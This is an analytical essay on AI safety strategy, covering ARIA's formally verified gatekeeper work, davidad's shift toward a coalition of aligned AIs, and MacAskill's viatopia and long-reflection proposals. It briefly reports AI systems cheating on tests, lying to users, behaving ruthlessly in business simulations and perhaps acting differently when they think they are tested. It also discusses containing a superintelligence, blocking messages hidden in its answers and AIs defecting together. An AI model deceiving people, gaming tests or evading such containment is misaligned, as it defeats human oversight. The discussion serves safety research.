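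ARIA moved the money to the toolkit and widened its scope from controlling physical systems, such as power grids, to also cover software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents. Davidad's preferred first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power, water and air traffic control systems, which once communicated over dedicated wires and now often use the internet. He wanted results sooner because he expected AI to change society sooner, and developers get feedback on software much faster than on physical infrastructure.

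He also hoped that AI companies would train their models on the toolkit. A model rewarded for passing tests can learn to cheat on them, whereas a proof has to cover every case. He later cautioned that a more capable model might find a way to prove a theorem subtly different from the one people intended.

ARIA then cancelled the second round of applications to physical systems. The first round was supposed to demonstrate a way of giving people access to powerful AI that was much safer than a general-purpose chatbot. A safer interface does much less good if anyone can get a comparable model without it, so this approach assumed that developers might not make the most dangerous models openly available. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page now describes that hypothesis as falsified.

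### Ammann's second thesis

Ammann's thesis, published in May 2026, no longer aims to make the gatekeeper a requirement for deploying AI. She considers timely international agreement on such a requirement "less likely" than before, and aims instead to make society more resilient to AI's dangers. AI agents can write more software in an hour than a human team used to in months, and people can't check it nearly that fast. The toolkit should let large groups of agents write software along with a proof that it meets its specification.

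The agents would share a database that accepts a theorem only if its proof passes a check, so they could build on each other's results without trusting each other. For systems too complicated for an ordinary proof, Ammann is betting on certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. For example, we can tell that a pendulum with friction will come to rest without calculating every swing, because its energy keeps falling. For a power grid, an AI could train a neural network to compute a quantity that behaves like the pendulum's energy, and a small trusted program would check that this quantity always falls as the grid returns to normal.

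People still have to write the specifications, and errors in them would matter more as AI took over the rest of the work. Part of the programme therefore studies how people can audit specifications and how to combine the preferences of everyone a specification affects.

The first target is cybersecurity. About a decade ago DARPA, the American military research agency, showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attack, including on a manned helicopter, but proofs for larger systems took far too much human effort. ARIA is giving eight projects £22 million to find out whether AI can reduce that effort. The projects' targets range from software for containing AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. Teams will work in eight-week sprints and adjust their goals as they go, according to ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*.

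This approach needs much less agreement than the original plan, because a water company with a verified firewall is safer even if nobody else has one. But it is no longer a phased plan, because it doesn't hold back any kind of AI and so has no restrictions to enforce or exit condition to meet. Ammann acknowledges that she is relying on AI to some extent. Nobody has to trust the agents blindly, but how much they can help depends on how well aligned they are, and she lists as an open question whether the best models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

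### Questions with only one answer

In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Davidad said that little had changed on the technical side. He compared unsafe AI to uranium, which engineers can put in a containment vessel and use to generate power. He thinks engineers could build containers that a superintelligence couldn't escape for at least another 20 or 30 years, and that people could use it safely wherever they can reliably audit the description of what counts as a hazard.

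People would give the superintelligence only problems with a single correct answer, to stop it from hiding messages in its answers. Davidad's example is a protective mask with a given cost, weight and efficiency. Many designs would qualify, and an AI could engrave a message on one of them. People would therefore add a ranked list of perhaps fifty tie-breakers that they don't much care about, such as the smoothest shape or the most uniform curvature. If each tie-breaker eliminated nine out of ten of the remaining designs, fifty could single out one design from 10^50. The AI would have to prove that its design was the only best one.

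He estimates that tasks people could specify this tightly generate 5% to 12% of GDP. In a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of America's, that is $1.5 trillion to $3.6 trillion a year. He didn't explain the range, so it is best treated as an informed guess. It also implies a large incentive to cheat, because a country that followed the rule would have to do the other 88% to 95% of its economic activity without superintelligence, while its rivals might not.

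Davidad is still confident about world models too. He wants a model that can support a proof of something like "the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%". He says people mistakenly expect a simulator that can forecast the weather fifteen years ahead. Neural networks could help find such proofs, since checking how far a proposed solution is from satisfying an equation is often easier than solving it. He thinks auditing the model's scientific assumptions would take thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists, with AI's help.

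Nobody could use any of this yet when he gave the interview, because the work on world models was still almost all theory. He expected some useful tools by the end of 2027. In 2022 he had predicted the whole project would take five to ten years, while one sceptic said 30 to 60. By his own account, the project is on schedule, but he thinks it would have to be ready now to prevent anyone from deploying a dangerous superintelligence.

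### The agreement that davidad no longer expects

Davidad said that all his work from 2022 to 2025 had assumed that somebody would develop a safe method and that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would then adopt it or an equivalent. He now considers this politically unfeasible, mainly because of China's effort to make its own advanced chips. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that scientists in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the kind of machine that only ASML sells. It could generate the necessary extreme ultraviolet light but had not produced a working chip. Asia Times reported that the government's target for working chips was 2028, though people involved thought 2030 was more realistic.

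In davidad's view, China's leaders have good enough reason to expect the machine to work that slowing down no longer looks like their best option. When it works, or even whether it does, hardly matters. He gave further reasons in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a dialogue with an interviewer who writes as Vals: models with public weights were getting close to very dangerous capabilities, and governments had lost much of their interest in AI safety since 2023.

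He also thinks that the companies and governments involved have become less afraid of their own AI. If everyone believed that the chance of catastrophe was 50% or more, he said, coordination would be very easy. Carlsmith's model of two rival countries shows how much the perceived risk matters. With his risks of 50% from racing and 10% from mutual restraint, a country should hold back if it values a shared world order more than 0.56 times as much as one of its own. Davidad puts the present risk at under 5%, and thinks that a long pause might reduce it to about 2%. With risks of 5% and 2%, the threshold rises to 0.97, which very few governments would meet.

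Davidad thinks it entirely feasible for the United States and China to agree on preventing misuse of AI, because both could sign such an agreement and go on racing. Under it, each would stop publishing the weights of its most capable models and offer the public only versions with filters that block help with things like biological weapons.

The programme's history is a warning for any plan to invent a safe method first and persuade everyone to use it afterwards. Davidad's research was roughly on time, but the political opportunity closed before the research was ready. Even a finished gatekeeper would have restricted what its users could do with AI, so governments would have agreed to use it only if they feared the alternative. ControlAI and the AI Futures Project at least try to secure an agreement before the research is finished.

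It is much weaker evidence that no agreement is possible. ARIA never had a working gatekeeper to offer, so no government has turned one down. Davidad's conclusion rests largely on his reading of a prototype that a later Reuters report still described as years from production. A Chinese machine would mostly weaken plans that depend on cutting off the supply of chips. Plan A, which argues that an agreement can be verified, would put inspectors in Chinese chip factories too, though China would have less to fear from sanctions. Davidad accepts that a serious enough accident could still persuade governments to shut everything down, though he thinks this is unlikely.

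### A coalition of aligned AIs

Davidad now expects both rogue AIs and a much larger number of aligned ones. The aligned AIs would have similar aims and could cooperate, while the rogue AIs would each have different aims. Formal verification would let the aligned AIs prove claims to each other, and they would rewrite the world's critical software so that rogue AIs couldn't break into it. The coalition would pay for itself by selling business software.

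The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, worried about AIs that do months of work reliably but have a one in a thousand chance of betraying their user. Davidad replied that if twenty AIs work together and each has a one in a thousand chance of defecting on a given day, a majority will never vote to defect. He is right if their failures are independent, because the chance that at least eleven of the twenty defect on the same day is then less than one in 10^27. But if they share a flaw and defect together, the chance is one in a thousand every day, or about 31% over a year.

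The safety of the coalition therefore depends on how different its members are. Davidad wants between 5 and 31 centres of power, with AIs from different companies and instructions that represent different cultures. He got those numbers from an analysis he did a few years ago and never wrote up. He thinks different instructions alone would probably be enough. That seems optimistic, since copies of a model have the same training whatever their instructions.

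He admits that his strategy has a gap, because he doesn't know how the coalition would start. His best guess is that somebody will set up a marketplace where AI agents trade, and that people will keep their agents in it because it pays. He expects that such a coalition would need at least several months, and probably a year or two, before it could defend anyone. He thinks cyberattacks will get considerably worse in the meantime.

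### From the seventies to under 5%

In 2022 davidad put the chance of doom between 70% and 80%. In the dialogue with Vals he gave 5% to 8%, and in the podcast interview less than 5%. He divided this remaining risk into five dangers of about one percentage point each: he could be wrong that AIs tend to become wise, solar farms that power AI could take over the land people need for food, someone could release an exceptionally bad biological weapon, a country could launch a first strike with a military AI, or two powerful but violent coalitions of AIs could go to war.

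Davidad's total for the chance of doom excludes some outcomes that others would call doom. He gives a 20% to 30% chance to a somewhat dystopian concentration of power. He also considers it certain that biological humans will gradually lose all their power over the next hundred years or so, but thinks this isn't necessarily bad, because people don't need power to flourish. He has long believed this, so it doesn't explain why his estimate fell. Anyone who counts permanent loss of control as a catastrophe could accept all his forecasts and still put the chance of doom near 100%.

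The fall comes mostly from davidad's moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. He compares moral truths to the quadratic equation, which Babylonian and Chinese mathematicians both discovered. He thinks a sufficiently thoughtful mind should discover them too, and that an AI trained on human writing starts close enough to them to keep improving. He describes this as his main disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who, on davidad's account, thinks a superintelligence could have almost any goal and that human values are special only because they are ours.

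### Evidence that he cannot transfer

For years davidad has questioned each new language model to see whether the models were becoming wise. He thought they weren't until 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 began to impress him. He thought two later versions of Opus were a step backwards, but that Claude Fable 5 resumed the progress. He calls this evidence "radically empirical", meaning that it consists of his own experience and he can't transfer it to anyone else. He told listeners that it would be wrong to adopt his view just because he was convinced, and suggested that they spend about $50 on long, friendly conversations with several models.

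More conversations of this kind can't settle the question, because a model that understood what is good and a model that had learned what thoughtful people like to hear would both give wise answers. Fable 5 makes the same point about itself in the introduction it wrote for the podcast.

Davidad also cites research on "emergent misalignment", in which models trained to write insecure code also behaved badly in unrelated ways, such as praising Hitler. He infers that a model represents good and evil as opposite ends of a single scale, so training it to be good in one respect should make it better in others. This is plausible, and others can check it, but the experiment doesn't show whether the good end of the scale matches what is actually good or only what most people write about goodness.

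However, in business simulations run by the company Andon Labs, Claude has been ruthless, while OpenAI's GPT models played more fairly. Davidad's explanation, which he says he can't prove, is that Anthropic tells Claude during some of its training that it is in a test and that breaking the rules is welcome, so Claude learned that its behavior in tests doesn't matter. If he is right, a single training decision can make a model he considers wise behave badly whenever it thinks a situation isn't real.

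*Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* is a January 2026 debate between Gabriel Alfour and davidad about whether AIs had discovered what is good. Alfour, whose projects include the Torchbearer Community that works with ControlAI, thought that neither people nor AIs had. He argued that if they had, they could answer old questions about abortion, embryo selection and the design of constitutions. Davidad offered answers on abortion and embryo selection, and Alfour disagreed with parts of both.

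Alfour's most practical objection was that current models regularly lie to him, in conversation and when they write code. Davidad agreed that they often try to deceive their users. He blamed this on hostile instructions and too much training on passing tests, and compared the models to a calculus student who understands differentiation but still makes mistakes in an exam. The comparison assumes that the models want to be honest, as the student wants to get the answer right, but Davidad needs to show this, because a model that lies may not want to be honest.

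Alfour also distrusted how davidad had gathered his evidence. He argued that people adapt to whatever they spend their time with, so someone who talks to AIs for hundreds of hours will come to find their answers convincing whether or not they are right. He would give more weight to judgements based on putting models in many realistic moral situations and recording what they did. Davidad conceded that he would have stayed away from language models if his only aim had been to protect his judgement, but he thought that understanding them was worth the risk.

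Alfour's argument is stronger. Davidad believed until about 2012 that very intelligent machines would be wise, doubted it from 2016 to 2023, and now believes it again. He has changed his mind twice and nobody else can examine his evidence, so one percentage point is very little to allow for the danger that he is wrong. His record counts for something, since he noticed early that models were improving faster than expected. He has also predicted that confusion about the classic moral dilemmas will have largely dissolved by 2032, which people can eventually check, though only loosely. Alfour called it irresponsible to bet humanity's future on a forecast so far removed from present experience.

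They also disagreed about slowing AI down. Alfour hopes for a twenty-year slowdown, the same period as in *A Narrow Path*. Davidad told him that it was too late and that "the only way out is through". In his dialogue with Vals, he said that a pause in 2023 would have been better, but that a pause now would leave the world with dangerous open models and without the aligned AIs it needs for defence. Vals asked whether anyone should rely on such impressions instead of a pause, which would reduce the risk on almost any theory.

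Yet in the later podcast interview, davidad said he would pause for about twelve years if he could set a policy for everyone, while researchers improved alignment methods. He opposes a pause mainly because he doesn't believe everyone would keep to it.

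## Viatopia: Forethought's proposal for a society that keeps its options open

Davidad doubts that the world will agree to stop short of superintelligence. MacAskill's viatopia essay, which the research nonprofit Forethought published in January 2026, is about what people should aim for if the world doesn't stop. MacAskill complains that some of the biggest companies are racing to build superintelligence while almost nobody has described a good society with superintelligence. He proposes a halfway stage in which superintelligence may already exist and do most of the world's work, but people put off any decision that would settle humanity's future for good.

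### A waystation instead of a destination

MacAskill defines viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". He compares humanity to adventurers lost in the wilderness who may not know where they should end up, but know they should climb to higher ground and look around.

MacAskill (2026) defines viatopia more exactly in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, a footnoted copy of the essay. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed "best feasible" outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go from here. The probabilities are those that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign.

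Under the formula, a society with a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction would qualify, although elsewhere in the essay MacAskill wants a viatopia to have very little risk of catastrophe. For people who don't think the value of a future can be put on a numerical scale, he offers a stricter test, which is closer to what most people would mean by "on track". It requires a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one.

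MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two older approaches. The first, utopianism, is to decide what the ideal society is and head straight for it. Writers have described ideal societies since Plato's *Republic*, and many of these now look dystopian, so he expects any utopia designed today to look just as bad to wiser descendants. The second is to fix the most urgent problems one at a time, which the futurist Kevin Kelly calls protopianism and the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. MacAskill sees a lot in its favour but thinks it gives people no way to set priorities when many huge problems arrive at once.

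A reader called Simon asked when a protopian and a viatopian would act differently, since both want wealth, science and safety. MacAskill gave an example in a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. A protopian sees deaths and poverty that AI could prevent, and may want superintelligence as soon as possible. A viatopian might accept a delay in those benefits in return for a lower risk of a permanent dictatorship. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that a risk of AI killing everyone soon is also an urgent problem. MacAskill replied that protopianism still offered no way to judge how much more that risk matters than other urgent problems. This seems right, though a protopian could get part of the answer by multiplying the risk's probability by its death toll.

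### What a viatopia would need

The political philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's equivalent list for a whole society includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and to gain from trade, and very low catastrophic risk. A viatopia should also keep many futures possible and be able to choose among them. People should be willing to reflect on their values, better arguments should tend to win, and nobody should be able to overturn these arrangements easily.

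MacAskill calls the list provisional. In the interview he put more weight on the questions behind it: how widely to spread power, whether AIs and future generations should have any, and when and by what procedure to make the biggest decisions.

A society may have to rule out some options to keep others open. MacAskill uses "lock-out" for a commitment meant to prevent worse ones. The United States Constitution is a partial example, since it fixes a procedure that later generations can use to change their minds. His boldest example is a ban on settling other star systems before 2100. Nearly all the resources anyone could ever use are in those systems, and latecomers may never be able to overtake the first ships to leave.

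MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, suggests a milder tool, laws that expire unless renewed. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the project that built the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements. Its members started to renegotiate after five years and had permanent agreements four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. MacAskill would use such clauses where people don't yet know enough to decide well, as with the rights of AIs. A law might lapse after 20 years, or after AIs had done a set amount of computing. The second option makes sense if AIs can compress decades of change into one year. He concedes that everyone might spend heavily on gaining influence before each renewal.

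### Survival multiplied by flourishing

The case for aiming at viatopia comes from *Better Futures*, an essay series MacAskill wrote partly with his colleague Fin Moorhouse. MacAskill treats the expected value of the future as the product of two numbers. Survival is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, for instance through extinction or a takeover by misaligned AI. Flourishing is how good the future will be on average if people avoid that loss, as a percentage of the best feasible future. His example uses 80% for survival and 10% for flourishing, which he says are close to his own views.

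| | Survival | Flourishing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| No risk of catastrophe | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Slightly better future | 80% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Best feasible future | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Removing all risk of catastrophe adds two percentage points, and so does raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5%. Raising flourishing to 100% adds 72 points, 36 times as much.

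If *S* is survival and *F* is flourishing, the ratio of the flourishing problem to the survival problem is *S*/(1 − *S*) × (1 − *F*)/*F*, which in the example is 4 × 9 = 36. Flourishing is the bigger problem whenever *S* is larger than *F*, so the argument depends on being fairly optimistic about survival. Someone as frightened as MIRI's leaders might put survival at 10% and flourishing at 50%. For that person, survival is nine times as big a problem as flourishing, and working out what to do after superintelligence can wait.

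The ratio compares the sizes of the problems but leaves out how much anyone can do about them. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view, because it is much less clear how to improve flourishing. He therefore claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable.

By the same numbers, the present world is far from a viatopia. Its expected value is 8%, less than a sixth of what the definition requires. Eliminating all risk of catastrophe would raise it to only 10%. With survival at 80%, flourishing would have to rise to 62.5% to meet the definition. If MacAskill's estimates are roughly right, a treaty that prevented every AI disaster would close only a small part of the gap.

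### Why a near-best future may be a small target

Ten per cent is a low score for a future without a catastrophe. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend it by imagining a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live as they like, with no war, little suffering even among animals, and a restored natural world. They argue that such a society could still miss most of what was possible because of a mistake its citizens might never notice.

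Digital beings are one example. If people own them like software, vast numbers of them may have far worse lives than they could have had. If they get the vote, they could soon outnumber humans and run everything, which would be a disaster if human values are especially important. The nature of wellbeing is another example. A civilisation that fills itself with machines feeling constant bliss would lose nearly all its potential value if friendship and knowledge matter in themselves, but so would a civilisation of rich, striving human lives if only experience matters.

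Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that such factors multiply. A society that scored 80% on each of ten factors would then achieve only about 11% of the possible value. If the factors added up instead, the same society would achieve 80%. They don't find the small-target view intuitively obvious, but they conclude that most plausible moral theories are demanding when examined closely.

Under their definition of value, if a future is 10% as good as the best feasible one, then an 11% chance of the best, with an 89% chance of extinction, is better than having that future for certain. (They add that it might still be wrong to take such a gamble on other people's behalf.) Plenty of people would be appalled to see anyone stake a common-sense utopia on those odds, even in a thought experiment, and they should use a figure higher than 10%. At 60%, the 36-fold difference falls to less than threefold,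 which still supports working on flourishing, but much less strongly.

People might also hit a small target by agreeing on what is good and aiming for it. MacAskill doubts they will agree by default, so he wants a stage devoted to steering.

### How far MacAskill supports a pause

In the viatopia essay, MacAskill asks whether people should speed AI up or slow it down, and leaves the question open. Tristan Katz, in a comment, thought this was dangerous. He compared it to describing a good nuclear future just before the bomb was invented, without adding that delay would be best. Another commenter replied that the comparison holds only if delay is possible, and that people act more readily on a positive vision than on a warning.

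MacAskill is clearer in *Better Futures*, where he recommends slowing the "intelligence explosion", the period when AIs improve AI extremely fast, because this would postpone many momentous decisions at once. A country with a big lead could slow down without falling behind, several countries could build AGI together, or governments could limit the number of chips and power stations built each year. He worries that software progress is hard to police and that each side could gain by cheating. But he thinks American and Chinese leaders would both be alarmed by an economy that doubled every six months, because they have the most to lose from a new world order.

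In the 80,000 Hours interview, he distinguished pausing now from pausing when AIs reach about human level and start to take over AI research. He definitely supports slowing down or pausing at the later point, because it may be the most dangerous period and because people could by then get help from good AIs and study the generation just before the dangerous one.

MacAskill thinks a halt to new training runs now would do harm. It would let the laggards, in which he includes China, Meta and xAI, catch up with a few leading companies that he considers surprisingly sensible. Companies could also keep stockpiling chips, so if anyone broke the pause, AI would advance even faster than before. Forethought objects to Plan A for much the same reasons. MacAskill would like algorithms to improve faster now, so that AI starts automating research while the world has fewer chips for it to use. This is close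 to the opposite of MIRI's plan to restrict research on algorithms.

He sees more promise in slowing the growth of computing power, and he supports tracking it. He also likes the idea of an emergency plan under which the United States and China would bring chips to Switzerland and destroy them together. But he would rather campaign for less burdensome measures that governments are more likely to adopt, such as requiring companies to prove that their models have no hidden goals.

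MacAskill's *Idea* (2026) proposes a trigger for the later slowdown. Once technical benchmarks and an expert panel confirmed that AI had crossed a threshold, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and call an international convention. This pause is much shorter than ControlAI's twenty years, though the convention could presumably agree on a longer one.

MacAskill's position therefore depends heavily on the date. In February he thought the time to pause was still to come. By October, OpenAI's agents were already completing many research tasks unaided. If the trigger is the automation of AI research, the panel would already have evidence to consider.

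### What would end it, and who could tell

MacAskill names no event that would end the viatopian stage, and he doesn't assume the stage must be long, since superintelligence could do an enormous amount of reflection in a short time. His definition implies that the stage ends when society commits irreversibly to a particular future. This would probably happen piece by piece. Sending the first ships to other stars would settle one question and passing a permanent law on digital minds would settle another, while the rest stayed open.

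A reader of Forethought's newsletter proposed that viatopia should never end. The reader argued that any grand vision a society settled on might be narrow in ways it wasn't yet wise enough to recognize, so people should keep treating their answers as provisional, even aeons from now. MacAskill's definition seems to allow this, because it is a standard for a society's whole history and doesn't require a final state.

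It is just as hard to tell when a viatopia has begun. To apply the 50% test, somebody would have to know how good each possible future is compared with the best one, and MacAskill wants a waystation because nobody knows that. An advanced AI could act as the well-informed observer, but people would first have to trust its moral judgement. People could instead check rougher signs, such as whether major laws expire, how many governments could block an irreversible decision, and what forecasters think the yearly risk of catastrophe is. A society might pass all of these checks and still be heading for a mediocre future. The exit from ControlAI's ban is vague, but everyone would know when the ban had started.

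### Could well-regulated markets do the job?

Simon argued that existing institutions might be enough. Governments would prevent any single superintelligence from cornering the market, tax harmful side effects, and leave the rest to markets. He cited the fundamental theorems of welfare economics, which he took to show that markets without failures maximise social welfare.

Toby Ord, the philosopher who promoted the long reflection with MacAskill, replied that the theorems don't show this. The first shows that an ideal market reaches a point where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. A world where one person owns almost everything and billions are poor can meet that condition. The second shows that markets can reach any such point, including the best one, if someone first redistributes wealth in the right way, and the good outcome may be mostly due to the redistribution. Simon agreed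 that redistribution mattered and said his main point was that people may not need brand new institutions.

His proposal has the advantage of being more definite than MacAskill's. But markets respond to people with money to spend, and the mistakes that worry Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly harm those without it, such as digital beings that somebody owns. Markets also provide too little of what MacAskill and his colleagues call moral public goods. Suppose a million people each value a dollar spent on ending poverty at a ten-thousandth of a dollar spent on themselves. None would give anything alone. A tax of one dollar each would raise a million dollars, which each person would value at $100. Yet each would do better still by not paying while the others did, so a voluntary arrangement tends to fail.

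Simon could call this one more market failure for governments to correct, and MacAskill has high hopes for trade. Someone who cares mainly about Earth and someone who wants to fill distant galaxies with happy lives could divide the universe and each get nearly everything they want, but a market can't establish who owns the galaxies in the first place.

### Is the idea too vague to guide anyone?

David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. Wiblin asked more bluntly whether the notion was vacuous, since it amounts to saying that people who want a good future should first reach a point where they are likely to get one.

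MacAskill accepted that viatopia is a framework for organising thought, but argued that it is not trivial, because it rules out some approaches. It counts against giving a superintelligence one fixed moral theory and handing control to it. It also counts against concentrating power in one actor to get through a dangerous period, an approach he says many people who worry about existential risk favour.

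His reply answers the charge of emptiness, but it is less effective against Mathers, because ruling out two bad plans doesn't help a government choose between two tolerable ones, such as an international AGI project and private companies under regulation. MacAskill told Wiblin he was agnostic and confused about that choice. Until he describes viatopia more fully, the concept is more useful for criticising plans than for making them. In January he promised later essays on what viatopia would concretely look like. Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill* lists eleven pieces from late January to June 2026, several on relevant subjects such as AI character and world government, but judging by their titles, none is the full description.

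### Who gains while the options stay open

Mathers also noticed that the essay contained nothing about concentrated power or wealth. The omission matters because waiting benefits some people more than others. If society leaves the rights of digital minds undecided for twenty years, companies will own those minds in the meantime. MacAskill himself expects the companies to train them not to ask for rights, so that the owners can keep the profits. When society returns to the question, the people who gained from the delay may be the ones who decide it.

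MacAskill agrees about the danger, despite what the essay left out. *Better Futures* discusses at length how to prevent coups and keep autocracies from becoming entrenched. He told Wiblin that any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views even after reflection, and that people who fight their way to absolute power tend to be worse than average. For similar reasons, he would rather see several democracies build superintelligence together than the United States build it alone. If each of five countries had a 30% chance (an invented figure) of turning authoritarian, the chance that all five would do so is about 0.2%. As with davidad's twenty AIs, this calculation assumes that the countries fail independently, but a technology that makes soldiers and workers unnecessary would tempt all five governments at once.

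Even widely shared power might not last, because competition could erode it before people had used it to choose anything. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists new competitive pressures among the grand challenges that advanced AI would bring. For example, a country that refrains from seizing resources in space may be dwarfed by one that doesn't. Competition can also change what people want. In the interview, MacAskill described how someone who expected a scheme for funding the common good could edit their own preferences to stop caring about it, and then refuse to pay. If everyone did this, nobody would still want what they had all once agreed was good.

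Competition can be useful. In Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", which MacAskill counts as a possible viatopia, communities try out different ways of life and anyone may leave, so the worse ones lose members. That works as long as no community can outgrow and absorb the others. Somebody has to enforce the right to leave, as well as the tax for the common good and the ban on settling the stars before 2100. MacAskill thinks a binding authority may be necessary for at least some of this. Such an authority could also close off the options it was meant to protect, and MacAskill acknowledges a "huge tension" between his fear of concentrated power and an international project strong enough to build superintelligence.

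## Forethought on deliberation: what a period of reflection is for and whether it would work

MacAskill counts the long reflection as one possible viatopia. He described it in 2018, and Toby Ord developed it in *The Precipice* (2020) as the middle phase of a plan for humanity. People would first reach "existential security", a state in which the risk of a permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. They would then work out what they want the future to contain, and only afterward take irreversible steps such as redesigning human biology or spreading to other stars.

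The risk of catastrophe has to stay low because reflection takes time. *What is existential security* explains that even a small yearly risk makes a catastrophe nearly certain if it continues for long enough. At 0.1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand. Ord wrote of a reflection lasting centuries or more. The Global Priorities Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years, in a definition quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020). MacAskill once imagined a million years. Keeping the total risk below 10% for that long would require a yearly risk of about one in ten million.

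### How AI could shorten the reflection

Reflection may not need to take centuries if AIs can do most of the thinking. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that research effort by AIs was growing about 25-fold a year, and research effort by humans about 4% a year. At that rate, research effort by AIs would grow more than 600-fold in the two years after it matched that of all human researchers.

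*For A Deep Reflection*, an essay by a blogger with colleagues at Forethought, concludes that people with AI help could make more progress in a few years than people alone could in a thousand. According to the blogger, Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact proposal.

A reader of the essay objected that AIs can combine existing ideas but can't think creatively, so reflection would still happen at human speed. That is hard to maintain after this year's results in mathematics. The reader's better objection was that any step in an argument may be mistaken, so people who reason for a long time without testing their conclusions will probably go wrong. If each step is 99% reliable, a chain of 100 steps is sound only 37% of the time. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, but nobody has a checker for moral arguments, and faster AIs might just reach the wrong conclusion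 sooner.

The reader would therefore have people reflect and expand into space at the same time. But expansion is one of the irreversible steps that reflection is supposed to inform, and people could try out many kinds of society without leaving the Solar System.

People would also slow the reflection down. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to choose his response. An AI might finish its work on moral philosophy within days, but voters and politicians would still have to understand the results, argue about them and decide whether to believe them. The length of the reflection would therefore probably depend more on how quickly people can change their minds than on the speed of the AI.

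### Would reflection need a world government?

In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) argues that no society could pause irreversible change for centuries without an extremely intrusive authority. Most large changes come from many small choices that happen to point the same way. Nobody decided that most people should live in cities, for example, but reversing the move to cities now would be enormously expensive. To prevent changes like this, an authority would need far more control over daily life than it takes to prevent a nuclear war, and Hanson thinks it would deserve the name "world government".

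Hanson also expects people to get used to a static society, and many to come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. He quotes another critic, Felix Stocker, who asked why people capable of philosophising together for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

Ord shared some of these worries. He thought a world government might become totalitarian or make bad values permanent, and he preferred the "bare minimum" of binding rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. But rules that prevent catastrophes don't prevent gradual change, so Hanson is right about any period of reflection that tries to prevent everything that would be hard to reverse.

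His objection is weaker against Forethought's version because it would restrict only a few steps. The clearest example is sending ships to other stars. A one-kilogram probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light would carry about as much energy as the world now uses in eight hours, so nobody could launch one secretly today. A launch would be easier to hide in a much larger economy, and a slower probe would need far less energy. Even so, inspectors would have to watch for launches rather than supervise how everyone lives.

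*The long reflection as the great stagnation* points out that a ban on settling the stars would eventually limit growth, and would do so sooner if the economy grew faster. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, humanity's energy use could grow roughly ten trillion-fold before it reached the total output of the Sun. That would take about a thousand years at 3% growth a year, but only 43 years if energy use doubled every year, as it might with AIs building factories. AI would shorten the reflection, but also bring forward the date when people had a strong economic reason to end it.

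### What cannot wait for better advice

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that if superintelligent advisers are coming, it makes sense to leave some hard problems to them. For example, someone who spends the next few years screening drug candidates by hand will soon see AIs do the same work far faster. They would also put off most preparation for nanotechnology, because they expect it to arrive late.

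Other problems will arise before the advisers exist. A politician or a company executive might seize a country with the help of AIs well short of superintelligence. That person would then control the superintelligence that was supposed to restore the balance of power. Persuasive AIs may also spread before anyone has AIs that can protect people from them.

Some opportunities will close early. The last major international agreement on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years with hardly any changes, so a treaty governments write in the next few years could still be in force when companies start mining asteroids. New institutions take years to negotiate. Heads of government serve for years, so whoever is in office when AI starts to advance very quickly may make most of the important decisions.

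Rivals can also reach some agreements only while neither knows who will win, because the winner would no longer have a reason to sign. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of building superintelligence first and China has a 20% chance, and that the winner would otherwise take everything. They could agree in advance to divide power and resources 80 to 20, whoever wins. If each government considers a fifth of everything 60% as valuable as having everything, and four fifths 95% as valuable (both figures are invented), the agreement raises China's expected value from 20% to 60% and America's from 80% to 95%.

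Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) treats agreements made under uncertainty as an exception to the rule that people should reflect before they commit. A summary, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, compares these agreements to home insurance, which people have to buy before they know whether lightning will strike their house.

This exception could undermine the rule. People who stake their future wealth on a deal they don't understand may never earn it back, because AIs will be doing the paid work. The summary proposes requiring people to show that they understand a deal and capping the share of future resources they can stake. Early deals look reasonable with a low cap, but governments would have to agree on the cap early too, before they had much idea what the resources would be worth.

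### Why more thinking may not produce agreement

Davidad expects sufficiently thoughtful minds to discover the same moral truths. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how likely it is that most people with power would come to an accurate view of what is good and want to act on it. They disagree with a surprising number of their early readers, who thought that even a global dictator would probably do so under the right conditions.

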